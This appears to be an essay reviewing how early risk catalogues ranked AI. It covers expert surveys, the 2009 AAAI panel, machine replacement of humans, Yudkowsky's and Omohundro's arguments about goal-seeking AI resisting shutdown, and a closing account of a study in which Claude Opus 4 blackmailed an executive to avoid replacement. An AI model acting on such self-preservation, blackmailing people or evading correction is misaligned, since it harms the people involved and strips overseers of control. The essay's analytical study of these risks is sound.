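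Two small surveys are better evidence than the opinions of two enthusiasts. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses from a January 2011 conference in Oxford, where about 41% of participants responded. The table gives the median dates.

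| Milestone | Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the Turing test | AGI conference, 2009 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | AGI conference, 2009 | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Doing virtually all human cognitive tasks | Oxford, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |

Neither group was typical. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive. They were also a minority in their profession. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) acknowledged in *How long until human-level AI?*, the academic version of the survey, that human-level AI took up only a fraction of the field's efforts.

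Researchers outside that minority were much more doubtful. Goertzel and colleagues describe a 2006 poll of academics at another conference, most of whom did not work on AGI. Asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen. "Every aspect" is a demanding standard, but the gap between the two groups is too wide for the wording alone to explain. A catalogue author could have found expert support for either view.

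The earlier dates have held up better. Williams reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Proving it was surely as hard as much Nobel-quality science, although a mathematician took part. In 2009 the median respondent gave AI only an even chance of reaching that standard by 2045. Posner's "several generations" now looks much too long, at least for abstract reasoning. The proof does not show that AI can do everything Moravec's robot must, which includes finding its way around a house, or that it meets the Oxford definition, which includes common sense and social skills. Opinion on when AI will reach that broader goal has moved surprisingly little. In a 2023 survey of 1,714 researchers, listed in a table kept by AI Impacts, the median date for an even chance was 2047, three years earlier than the Oxford figure.

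Fast progress doesn't show how dangerous AI is. A forecaster could correctly predict when a machine would prove great theorems and still be wrong about whether it would harm anyone.

### This decade and this century

Suppose Posner had been right that no dangerous machine could exist until fifty years after his book. Suppose also that one had an even chance of arriving in the next fifty years, and a one in ten chance of then killing everyone. For comparison, assume nuclear war has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, close to what the 2008 poll implied.

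| Chance of extinction | First 10 years | First 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| AI | 0 | 0 | 5% |

With these invented figures, AI ranks below nuclear war for the first half-century but is five times as dangerous over the whole century. If the chance of AI arriving in the second half-century were 10% instead of 50%, the two hazards would tie at 1%. But a 10% estimate requires a lot of confidence about technology fifty to a hundred years ahead. Even the most pessimistic of the 21 people at the AGI conference gave some of the milestones at least a 10% chance of being reached within a few decades.

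How much AI's expected arrival date matters depends on the catalogue. Leslie's estimate covered five centuries, and he included grey goo although he thought it two or three centuries away, so a delay of some decades was hardly a reason to discount AI. Rees had a better reason, because he was asking what might wreck civilisation by 2100. In 2013 he still expected robots with superhuman intellect only "within a few centuries", and if he was right, they barely belonged on his list.

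Bostrom and Cirkovic warned against confusing the date AI arrives with the speed of change afterwards. Someone could expect computers to take a very long time to match an average person, then only a short time to become vastly more capable. Waiting because AI is decades away is sensible if machines improve slowly enough for people to watch them approach. But if the last stretch is sudden, people who wait until the danger is visible will have no time to act.

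Yudkowsky and colleagues gave one reason to expect a sudden change. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep getting cheaper, and whoever writes the right program will be able to run many fast copies at once. They admitted that progress also tends to slow because researchers make the easiest improvements first. Nobody knew which effect would dominate. In his own chapter in the 2008 volume, Yudkowsky called it misguided or "downright suicidal" to ignore the problem because AI didn't exist yet, since the mathematics of a safe design would take years to develop.

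Waiting also requires an agreed signal to start work. The Oxford survey asked participants to name a milestone that would convince them that human-level AI was less than five years away. Their answers included machines at the level of a rat, an ape, a toddler and a child of seven or eight, as well as an AI that could do AI research as well as a person. Some participants couldn't think of a milestone. If they had each waited for their own signal, they would have started work at very different times.

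### The profession's view in 2009

A few weeks before the AGI conference, a more eminent group met at Asilomar in California and was far less worried. Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. Because the members were leading AI researchers, their conclusions are probably the best guide to what the profession thought at the time.

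Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were and focusing on nearer-term problems, such as malicious software that might learn about its victims over a long period before acting against them, and the question of who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

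The interim report gives no probability. It recommends explaining "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" to outsiders but doesn't explain that rationale itself. The panel's comfort seems to have rested largely on timing. The clearest support for it is the pace of the field, which AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. The chairs contrasted this with the 1975 Asilomar meeting of molecular biologists, held during a moratorium on experiments that were already possible.

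Still, the panel wanted more research on verifying what complex systems would do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", since it is hard to be very sure that one is unlikely without first defining it.

A critic of these sceptics could add that AI researchers had a stake in the public's good opinion of AI. Bostrom and Cirkovic raised this worry about physicists, who might play down the danger from accelerators their profession wants to run. They also noted that some experts might exaggerate a danger to get attention. Both possibilities apply to AI, and the second applies to the Singularity Institute as much as to anyone, so looking at motives doesn't settle much.

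The panel's view of the pace of AI progress did not last. Five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that members had seen "no high urgency for immediate action", and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. By then a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. The advance came from neural networks, an approach that many researchers had abandoned, and Selman admitted that nobody had predicted it. This seriously weakens an argument based on timing, but it does less damage to the panel's doubts about losing control, which might have been right even if AI advanced sooner than expected.

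In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the long-running project of that name to the panel's 2008–09 study.

### No track record

Sandberg gave no number for superintelligence in his 2014 list because there was too little evidence. The two conference surveys show how limited the evidence was. In 2009, four of the 21 respondents put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60% regardless of who built the first machine to pass the Turing test, while the others' estimates varied widely. At Oxford, many people each gave a lot of weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

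A missing record justifies a wide range of estimates, but not a low figure. A reader who is 95% sure that the risk from AI is 0.1%, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 10%, should estimate the overall risk at about 0.6%. That is six times the figure she is nearly certain of, because the unlikely high value dominates the average. The same arithmetic raises the estimate for any danger that nobody can quite rule out, so taking the 10% seriously requires some positive reason. For AI, that reason has to come from an argument about what such machines would do.

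The catalogues didn't dismiss other hazards for lacking a historical record. Posner made up numbers when he couldn't find any, as Parson complained.

Molecular nanotechnology is the closest comparison because it was just as hypothetical as superintelligence. Yet Bostrom ranked it higher in 2002, and respondents to the 2008 poll rated its weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction. The chemists Richard Smalley and George Whitesides had argued in 2001 that self-copying machines were unlikely to reduce the world to grey goo. Posner was at least consistent in setting both technologies aside. Anyone who ranked nanotechnology near the top couldn't fairly rank AI near the bottom for lack of data.

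There is a better defence of that order. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who wrote the chapter on nanotechnology in the 2008 volume, based much of their case on how people behave. Some powerful person might be insane, a conflict between two armed states might escalate, or an over-sensitive automated weapon might go off by accident. History offers plenty of evidence about all of these. The unknown part was whether the technology would work. With AI there was a second unknown, what the machine itself would try to do, and no historical record helps with that. This makes an estimate for AI more uncertain than one for nanotechnology weapons, though not necessarily lower. (Interest in the dangers of nanotechnology later faded anyway.)

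By 2008, AI had a record of missed deadlines. Moravec conceded that robotics had "failed rather completely" to fulfil the predictions of the 1950s. This was a fair reason to doubt his date of 2040, but it had no bearing on how an advanced machine would behave.

### The stuff of science fiction

Rees called the singularity "probably science fiction" in 2004, and the Asilomar panel introduced worries about AI by saying that novels and films had popularised them for decades. Joy (2000) already accepted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could remake the world, but he too had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that they were near. Joy was impressed because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor, which is only a slightly better guide than the genre in which an idea usually appears.

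Writers of fiction can be right about hazards. Rees opened his foreword to the 2008 volume with a 1903 lecture by H. G. Wells, who listed things that might end the human story, including pestilence and "something from space". Both have chapters in the book. Asteroids also appear in films, but nobody would leave them out of a catalogue for that reason.

A more careful version of the complaint is that fiction has taught people to imagine the wrong disaster. Yudkowsky and colleagues agreed. They considered a rebellion by machines that resent their low status to be science fiction, and worried instead about machines that would need the resources people live on. Rejecting the film plot therefore doesn't weaken their argument. The Asilomar panel also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so its scepticism wasn't only a reaction to films.

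In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky warned that every extra detail makes a story less probable, even though it often makes the story more convincing. He did not entirely avoid this problem himself. A few pages later he described a machine that designs proteins, orders the DNA by email and tricks somebody into mixing the vials, all within about a week. He offered this as one imaginable route and expected a cleverer mind to find a better one. That is a reasonable defence of the general claim, but the example itself adds very little evidence, and a reader could sensibly find it far-fetched.

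### Little for law and policy to do

McCluskey, in his review of Posner, doubted that better laws could do much about AI, and so did some of the people most worried about it. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that controls on nuclear weapons work by restricting uranium and plutonium, while the raw material for AI was already in people's phones and dishwashers. He thought limits on supercomputers would not last, because the next generation of laptops would be just as fast, and he would not campaign for such limits or bother to oppose them. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that AI promised such large benefits, and such an advantage over competitors, that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce.

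These arguments are about what to do and don't change the size of the danger. If anything, a hazard is worse if no treaty can contain it. Yudkowsky held this view of regulation and still thought AI one of the gravest risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic accepted that nobody can prevent a supervolcano from erupting, yet they gave supervolcanoes a chapter and suggested storing more grain than the world's two-month supply.

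The difficulty is a good reason for a policy book such as Posner's to spend few pages on AI. But research was also an option, and law had more to offer than the pessimists thought. The Asilomar panel identified legal questions worth studying straight away, such as whether existing liability rules were adequate for machines that choose medical treatments or weapons targets. Selman later thought researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but he expected restricting the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, to be much harder. He saw more promise in building safeguards into the systems, such as limits on their behaviour that engineers could prove would hold.

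## Whether replacement by machines counted as a catastrophe

Most people who ranked AI low doubted that machines would overtake humanity, or expected it to take a long time. But someone could also expect it soon and leave it off a list of disasters because they welcomed it. Hans Moravec took roughly this view in *Mind Children* (1988). Replacement would be extinction unless intelligent machines were humanity's descendants, as Moravec believed, in which case it would be not much worse than one generation giving way to the next.

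### Moravec's artificial descendants

Moravec expected humanity to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he called this future "not oblivion". He argued that people pass on both genes and a culture, which they store in brains, libraries and, increasingly, computers. Culture still needed human bodies to sustain it, but he expected machines to do more and more of this work until they could maintain, copy and improve themselves. Culture could then evolve without biology, and human DNA would be "out of a job". He expected machines as complex as people within the next century.

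Moravec had a personal reason for welcoming replacement by machines, since so much of a person's mental life dies with the body. He thought people might escape this loss by becoming machines themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, quotes him as saying that a person is a pattern and a process, so that "if the pattern is preserved, I am preserved". On this view, moving someone's mind from a brain to a computer does not kill them. Minsky (1994) had a similar hope in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, where he expected people eventually to replace their brains entirely, using nanotechnology.

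Moravec sometimes argued only that replacement was coming, not that it would be good. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University includes in a collection of predictions, he said that progress is "inflicted on people" in the same way as natural evolution. Bostrom later answered this kind of thinking by saying that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would conclude that the outcome was good.

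The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that replacement would be good. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, published in Philosophy Now, he proposed that people build intelligent machines and then bring about their own extinction. He pointed to the damage humans do, citing biologists who thought up to a fifth of all species could disappear within thirty years. That damage is a reason for people to behave better, or at most to die out, but it doesn't show that machines should replace them. The case for replacement also requires that the machines' existence be worth something.

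### Leslie's doubt about machine consciousness

Some AI researchers hoped that machines replacing people would be happier than people, which would require the machines to be conscious. In 1996, Leslie wrote that it was "far from clear" that they would be, and he suspected that "bad philosophy" lay behind the enthusiasm for replacement. If the machines were not conscious, people might hand the world over to successors that could not enjoy it.

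Leslie's argument doesn't require him to show that machines can't be conscious. If a future full of conscious machines would be worth twice as much as a human one, and a future full of unconscious machines would be worth nothing, replacement would have the higher expected value only if the chance of machine consciousness was above 50%. If the conscious future were worth ten times as much, a chance above 10% would be enough, so an enthusiast who imagines trillions of happy machines could accept a lot of doubt. But replacement would be irreversible, so if there was any prospect of settling the question, it would make sense to wait, even for someone who thought consciousness 90% likely.

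Joy recalled Kurzweil saying that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle replying that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Searle's objection would be a good reason to think that nobody could survive becoming a robot, but robots might still replace people, since an unconscious machine might do every job better and win every war. Leslie, who had the same doubt about consciousness, accepted that replacement might happen and questioned only whether it would be worth having.

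Moravec saw the beginnings of awareness in robots that carried an internal picture of their surroundings, and believed this would develop into consciousness comparable to a human's. In The New Atlantis's account of the case for replacement, a machine that responded exactly as people do would give us the same evidence of consciousness that we have for any mind except our own. This isn't quite true, because other people also have brains like ours, and a machine might have nothing similar.

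Nobody has settled the matter since. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of three recent books on animal and machine minds, opens by stating that we don't know what consciousness is, which things have it or how to test for it. Leslie's doubt is therefore about as reasonable now as it was in 1996, although machines have become far more capable.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should therefore prevent human extinction. This argument would count against replacement even by conscious machines, because if the value is absolute, no number of happier machines could make up for losing it. But a machine that was sentient, conscious and rational would seem to have the same kind of value. The argument therefore supports keeping humans alongside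 such machines better than it supports never building them.

### What Bostrom's definition protects

Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential, and doesn't mention the human species. This is consistent with the rest of his 2002 paper, in which he counts remaining human forever as a disaster. He even wrote that we would have no chance of avoiding existential risks without technology, because failing to develop it would be one.

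A species-based definition would instead count any event that ended biological humanity. The two definitions therefore classify some events differently.

Suppose that conscious machines replace people over two centuries, as people choose to have fewer children. The machines have friends, curiosity and long, happy lives. This is not an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth continues and may do better than before. Under a definition based on the survival of the human species, it is as complete a disaster as an asteroid that kills everyone.

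The case is harder if the machines kill everyone and then live happily. Under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, this still isn't an existential disaster, although it would be the worst crime in history. He came close to this problem when he considered the view that a desirable posthuman world should include as many as possible of the people now alive. On that view, the killing would count as an existential disaster, but so would a peaceful transition in eighty years, because nearly everyone alive today would die before it arrived. Bostrom called this a profound problem about value and didn't try to solve it.

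In the second case, the machines that replace humanity are brilliant but unconscious. They build cities, prove theorems and settle other planets without feeling anything. This is an existential disaster if "potential" means the capacity for lives worth living, but not if it means the capacity to do impressive things. Bostrom's later work leaves little doubt that he meant something like the former.

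The third case is his own example of a machine that turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem. Both definitions count this as a disaster, but it fits awkwardly into his classes. He listed it among the bangs, in which Earth-originating intelligent life dies out, but the machine also comes from Earth and is extremely intelligent. If it counts as intelligent life, then intelligent life has survived, and the disaster is that one machine has wasted almost all of that life's potential. If machines don't count as life, then the happy machines in the first case don't count either, and humanity's replacement by them is extinction.

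Judging whether replacement by machines is a catastrophe requires asking whose lives matter as well as who is intelligent. In 2002, Bostrom described the superintelligence as annihilating "humankind", which defines the loss by species. His more careful 2013 paper moved toward the question of whose lives matter by referring to the potential for "desirable future development".

The choice of definition can change AI's rank even when two authors agree completely about what will happen. The probabilities below are invented.

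| Outcome | Chance | Species-based definition | Bostrom's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious machines with rich lives replace people | 3% | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Unconscious machines replace people | 2% | Counts | Counts |
| A machine with a trivial goal kills everyone | 1% | Counts | Counts |
| **Risk from AI** | | **6%** | **3%** |

If nuclear war has a 4% chance of killing everyone, AI is the greater risk under the species-based definition and the smaller one under Bostrom's. An author who read "intelligent life" literally, and accepted unconscious machines as an example of it, would put the risk from AI at only 1%. The figure for nuclear war is the same under all three readings, because a nuclear war would leave no successors.

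A species-based definition would also exclude one of Bostrom's shrieks, in which a superintelligence keeps people alive but permanently limits what they can become, because the species would survive. Adopting the narrower definition would therefore remove some AI disasters and add others, and the table would need more rows to show which effect was larger.

### The society with nobody in it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how people might arrive at the second case without a programming mistake. Bostrom circulated a draft in May 2001 and outlined the argument in his 2002 paper, so he was working on both papers at about the same time.

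In his first scenario, some people become uploads, minds that run on computers, and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts can now hire an arithmetic module better than its own, and it can hire others to put its thoughts into words and make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, as people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to the rest.

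Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules that trade with one another. Bostrom compared this arrangement to a company, which can be very complex but has no feelings beyond those of its staff. Here there would be no staff, so the economy might be enormously rich but would be "an uninhabited society", with nobody to benefit from the wealth.

Bostrom thought this would be a catastrophe because the world would not contain "even the right kind of machines", and he said explicitly that replacing biological humans with machines was not the problem. He saw no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. He agreed with Moravec about bodies and with Leslie about consciousness. Under a species-based definition, the disaster happens when the last biological human dies or uploads, but under Bostrom's, everything could still be going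 well at that point, and the disaster comes later, when conscious minds disappear.

In a second scenario the workers stay conscious but have nothing to live for. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not always be useful. The most competitive worker might do dull work without a break, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

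Both scenarios depend on fierce competition, and Bostrom explained why it might arise. Humans reproduce slowly and often choose to have few children, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once, and their numbers might double in a few days or less. If they doubled every three days, one upload would become more than eight billion in about 99 days. No economy could keep up, so average income would fall until uploads could hardly afford to make more copies. Anyone who spent time on hobbies would then be at a disadvantage.

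The argument has some weak points, most of which Bostrom acknowledged. The most efficient unit might turn out to be about the size of a human mind, because modules that have to work closely together may need to be made for one another. Play and art might also survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has, though he suspected that advanced beings would find it cheaper to hire an auditor to confirm their abilities. He wanted to undermine the assumption that evolution, left to itself, produces good outcomes, and didn't claim that either scenario would happen.

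Bostrom's proposed remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious beings who lead worthwhile lives without falling behind competitors, as a country acting alone would. The singleton might be a democratic world government or a benevolent superintelligence, so Bostrom again considered AI as a remedy as well as a danger. He also recognised that a singleton could become a permanent tyranny.

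### Posner's near-gods

Posner was much more attached to human beings as they are. The economist David Friedman had described turning people into more or less immortal "near-gods" as the upside of rapid scientific progress this century. Posner called this "rather a dubious plus" and suggested that it could be a form of extinction, because a person and a near-god have so little in common (pp. 148–149). He compared the change to the fate of early hominids, which people usually regard as extinct rather than as an earlier stage of humanity.

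The comparison covers two different kinds of ending. Some early hominids died out and left no descendants, which is extinction in the ordinary sense. Others changed so slowly over many thousands of generations that no parent ever had a child of a different species. They too are gone, but no disaster happened to them. If people turned into near-gods that gradually, it is hard to say who would have lost anything.

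Posner's case is stronger if the change happens within one lifetime. An essay in The New Atlantis makes a similar objection to Moravec. A mind with perfect memory, far faster thoughts and no body might be related to its human original only as an adult is to a baby, and few adults remember being babies. The essay also expresses doubt that we could judge whether such a life was better, any more than a lemur could judge ours. This is a good reason for humility about such minds, but it is also a reason not to confidently call the change a catastrophe.

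Some people now take the continuity for granted. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports an AI researcher's account of a recent dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests they were lucky to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could upload their consciousness instead. He assumed that an upload would be conscious, which Leslie doubted, and that it would still be the same person, which Posner doubted. He also treated an upload as a kind of child, although copying a living adult seems more like a way to avoid dying than to have a family.

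Rees expected changes nearly as large but treated them mostly as part of the long history of the cosmos. He wrote in his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume that our descendants might cease to be distinctively human within centuries. He gave a 2015 article the blunter title *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*. As an astronomer used to thinking in billions of years, he may have found it natural that humans are not the last stage of evolution. He could therefore worry about a virus that wrecked civilisation in 2050 without regarding the eventual end of the human species as a comparable loss.

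### How a species-based definition would change the lists

Leslie already used a species-based definition of catastrophe. The subtitle of *The End of the World* refers to human extinction, and his 70% in Times Higher Education's review is the probability that "the human race" avoids it. Replacement by computers counts as extinction under that definition whether or not the computers are happy, so adopting it would not change AI's ranking. Bostrom's definition might have lowered the ranking, but only if Leslie had also changed his mind about machine consciousness, because he was worried about machines with no lives worth living.

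The effect on Bostrom's list would be much larger. He put the probability of an existential disaster at no less than 25%, which leaves at most 75% for futures in which, in his terms, a posthuman civilisation arrives and goes well. If a fifth of those futures contained no biological humans, a species-based definition would add as much as 15 percentage points to the risk of extinction. That is more than twice the 6.25% upper limit that his ranking implies for badly programmed superintelligence, if the total is 25% and all of it comes from bangs. "Replacement" could then easily rank first, which would mean listing the outcome Bostrom hoped for as the greatest danger. Not all of it would be due to AI, since many of the successors might be uploads or people who had enhanced themselves.

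Rees gave civilisation even odds of surviving until 2100. He thought replacement by machines was probably centuries away, so counting it as a catastrophe would hardly have changed his ranking of hazards for this century. If he had been writing about the next thousand years, a definition of catastrophe based on the human species might have put replacement at the top, because he thought it almost certain.

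The effect of redefining extinction on Posner's list is less obvious. His remark about near-gods suggests that he leaned towards a species-based definition, but he excluded superintelligent machines because they were decades away, a reason that applies under either definition. His method is also a problem, because he valued the harm of a disaster by what people would pay to avoid it, and many people might pay a great deal to become near-gods. If everyone made the change voluntarily, it would count as a benefit in his calculation, even though he thought the result might be extinction.

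The participants in the 2008 poll estimated the chance of human extinction, so their 5% for AI should already include replacement by happy machines, and a species-based definition couldn't raise it. Bostrom's definition could have raised or lowered the figure, because it excludes friendly replacements but includes disasters in which people survive with their potential permanently limited. Since AI was tied for first with nanotechnology weapons, even a small change could have broken the tie. The survey didn't ask what would remain after human extinction, so there is no way to know how many participants had a friendly replacement in mind.

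## Arguments that AI differs in kind from other hazards

People who disagreed about whether happy machines would be acceptable successors could still agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a disaster. Some also argued that it would differ in kind from a war or a plague, so a ranking based on experience with other hazards would place AI too low. Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this in the early catalogues, in his chapter of the 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic.

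Yudkowsky wrote most of the chapter well before it appeared. In a draft dated 31 August 2006, he wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject to cite "as of January 2006" (Yudkowsky, 2006). The published text refers to "this writing in 2007", so he was still revising it then. Other writers later stated parts of his case more carefully. His case consists of five arguments, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

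### A hazard that pursues a goal

Yudkowsky described a superintelligence as a powerful optimisation process, meaning a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". His example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict where they will end up. If the friend had set out from a different house, every turn might have been different and the destination would have been the same. The argument about AI runs as follows:

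1. A superintelligence would steer events towards a target by whatever means worked.
2. If a defence blocked one route, it would look for another, possibly one that the defenders had not imagined.
3. A bomb, a virus or a strangelet does not look for another route.
4. Defences that are good enough against those hazards may therefore fail against a superintelligence.

The third premise is true of the weapons but not of the people who use them. A terrorist who finds an airport well guarded may attack a railway station instead, and the lone fanatic who worried Rees would pursue a goal just as an AI would.

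Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much more intelligent the machine is. Police can often guess what terrorists will try because the two are roughly equal in intelligence. He thought people underestimate how large the gap could be because the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein and a village idiot, a difference he compared to a few millimetres of height among giants. The gap between humans and wolves is more relevant, since a wolf can't plan a defence against guns without understanding what a gun is. So the argument is strong for a machine far beyond human ability but weak for one only as clever as a gifted criminal, though such a machine might be easy to copy.

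The argument also needs a reason to expect a bad target. Yudkowsky coined the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for jumping from what a superintelligence could do to what it would do. It could bake a city-sized cheesecake, but nobody should expect it to. People commit the same fallacy when they conclude that an AI would wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, just because it could.

He described two ways in which well-meaning programmers might give a machine a bad target. In a philosophical failure, they build what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing. Early communists, for example, mistakenly expected their revolution to make people happier and richer. An AI with human welfare as its goal could learn from that mistake. If its makers had instead made communism or any other political system the goal, it would carry on, because they had programmed in the means and left out the end. The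 enthusiasts Leslie criticised for wanting machines as successors may have been committing a philosophical failure, if those machines would not be conscious.

In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what its authors think it does. Yudkowsky told a story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using half of their 200 photographs. It classified the other half perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. All the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. (Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report and warned that the story might be apocryphal.)

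He used the story against Bill Hibbard's proposal that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and then treat that happiness as their basic value. A weak machine could obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so it would behave well in every test, but a superintelligence might obtain them by covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that the comparison with tanks does not apply to learning from rewards in general, and described a design in which people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This is an improvement while people can still correct the machine. After that, the design has a similar weakness, because a superintelligence that valued agreement might get it most easily by altering people's brains.

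### A disaster with no survivors

The second argument concerns what happens after something has gone wrong:

1. Some people survive most disasters because they are far away, well supplied or lucky.
2. A superintelligence with a bad goal could reach those people too, and might have no reason to spare them.
3. An AI disaster would therefore tend to be total, and refuges would do little to help humanity recover.

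Robin Hanson's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic illustrates how much differences in people's ability to survive could lower the risk of extinction, although he did not apply it to AI. He assumed that wars far worse than any on record would follow the pattern of past conflicts, in which wars that kill at least ten times as many people are only about 2.6 times rarer. If everyone is equally vulnerable, so that a strong enough disaster kills them all, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If people's ability to survive varies with where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are, the chance drops below 1 in 3 million.

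The figures are illustrative, but in this model most of humanity's protection from extinction comes from the hardiest few people. An enemy that searched for survivors would remove much of that protection. Hanson also noted that refuges are worth building mainly for disasters in which individual resistance varies. When it doesn't vary, he thought the best anyone could do was to prevent large disasters, which was also Yudkowsky's advice about a hostile AI.

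The second premise is the weak point because it assumes almost unlimited power. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI with the abilities of a human genius would be "not much more of a threat than a hostile human genius". Participants in the 2008 poll also allowed for AI disasters that left most people alive.

Yudkowsky doubted that machine intelligence would advance from the level of an amoeba to that of a village idiot and then stop just beyond Einstein. He pointed out that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about half a millionth of the speed of light, and that a brain a million times as fast as a human one is physically possible. Such a brain would do a year's human thinking in 31 seconds. He expected such a mind to seek a faster way to act on the world than giving orders to people, probably through molecular nanotechnology.

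His second defence was that absolute power is a "conservative engineering assumption", meaning that a design is flawed if it would hurt people once it had unlimited power. This is good advice for an engineer but not much help in ranking hazards. A bridge builder should allow for a queue of fully loaded trucks on every span, even though a traffic forecaster should not predict one. The argument gives good reason to think that the worst AI disaster would leave nobody alive, but much less reason to think that a typical one would.

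### The same means for almost any goal

A machine with a harmless goal might seem to be a harmless machine. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that it isn't. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, used "drives" for tendencies that will appear in advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument can be put in four steps:

1. An advanced AI chooses its actions by how well they serve its goal.
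2. More resources, continued operation and an unchanged goal would each help it to achieve almost any goal.
3. Almost any advanced AI will therefore seek all three, unless its design prevents this.
4. People need some of the same resources and may want to switch the machine off or change its goal, so their interests will conflict with what it does.

A machine whose only aim is to count the stars, for example, would have reason to avoid being unplugged, because it couldn't finish, and to acquire more telescopes, because it would count faster, even if nobody gave it a desire to live. Yudkowsky made the point about resources in 2001, and Omohundro later added that the machine would protect itself and its goals. In a talk published as a transcript in 2009, Omohundro extended the conclusion to almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those that speakers at the conference had discussed.

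Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) separates two claims that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves, improving their technology and acquiring resources. The separation is useful because critics usually reject only one of the two. They reject orthogonality if they expect a very intelligent machine to become kind, and instrumental convergence if they expect a machine with a modest goal to leave everyone alone.

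Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called OpenCog, doubted the first claim. In an October 2010 essay on the website of the think tank IEET, he wrote that great intelligence might tend to bring "a sense of connectedness with the universe", which would discourage a machine from crushing other minds. He said he wasn't at all certain of this, and he offered no mechanism.

The second claim has minor exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and a weak AI that destroys itself to make way for a stronger one with the same goal. A more serious objection is that "almost any goal" counts every possible goal, but engineers don't choose goals at random. If 99% of possible goals are dangerous but engineers nearly always pick from the other 1%, the risk is small.

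Yudkowsky agreed that it was a mistake to ask what AIs in general would do. He wanted people to choose one design that they had solid grounds to believe would have good effects, as a civil engineer does with a bridge. The disagreement is therefore about how hard it is to choose such a design. Muehlhauser and Helm drew on psychology and neuroscience to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. Goertzel thought human values were fairly robust, since they had already changed a great deal and taken many forms. He expected machines to learn them by interacting with people, not from a formal definition.

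Engineers might also build machines that have no goals of their own and only answer questions or carry out set tasks. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that such machines might be a useful first step. But he expected the arrangement to be unstable, because sooner or later somebody would build an autonomous machine, if only by copying a human brain.

When Omohundro and Bostrom wrote, the argument rested almost entirely on reasoning. Researchers have since tested it on language models. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had 16 models handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to protect itself or its goal. In a separate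 check, the model attempted blackmail far more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

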